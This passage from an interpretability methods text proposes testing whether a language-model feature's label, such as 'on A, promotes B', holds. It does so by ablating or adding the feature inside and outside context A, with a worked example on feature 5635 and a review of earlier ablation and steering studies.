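$$E_{\text{in}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in \text{inside}} \left[ L_B(x, a_x) - L_B(x, 0) \right] \qquad E_{\text{out}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in \text{outside}} \left[ L_B(x, \bar{a}) - L_B(x, 0) \right]$$

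Here $a_x$ is the feature's natural activation on text $x$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of those values. The results would support different labels:

| Effect inside A | Effect outside A | Best label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Near zero | "On A, promotes B", with B depending on the context |
| Clear | Clear | "On A, promotes B"; "say B" is also accurate |
| Near zero | Clear | Drop the link; B appears only under steering |
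| Near zero | Near zero | Drop B |

Probabilities would need to be reported as well as log-odds, particularly for late layers. A feature close to the output gives its tokens a similar boost wherever it is active, but that boost can matter in one place and not in another. Suppose the "Top" feature raises the logit of "ography" by 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20. A 5% chance of the token after "Top" would rise to about 51%, while a 0.001% chance after some other word would rise only to about 0.02%. The log-odds would change equally in both places, but the model would be likely to write "ography" only after "Top".

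Researchers have already run parts of this test. Liu and Deng removed features from texts that naturally activate them, and Arad and colleagues amplified features after a neutral prompt. The closest precedent is an experiment on a rhyming couplet, in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at one token position at a time. The change affected the final word only when made at the line break, where the planning features are normally active. The experiment covered one poem, used hand-labelled features and varied the position instead of the text, but it shows that a feature's effect can depend heavily on where it is active.

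For feature 5635, the texts inside A could end in "the race" or "the funeral", and the texts outside A could be the same sentences ending in "the door". The B tokens would include "day" and "weekend". If removing the feature made those tokens less likely after "the race", the label could keep its link between A and B. Adding the feature after "the door" would show whether the effect needs the event word or the word only indicates where to expect the effect.
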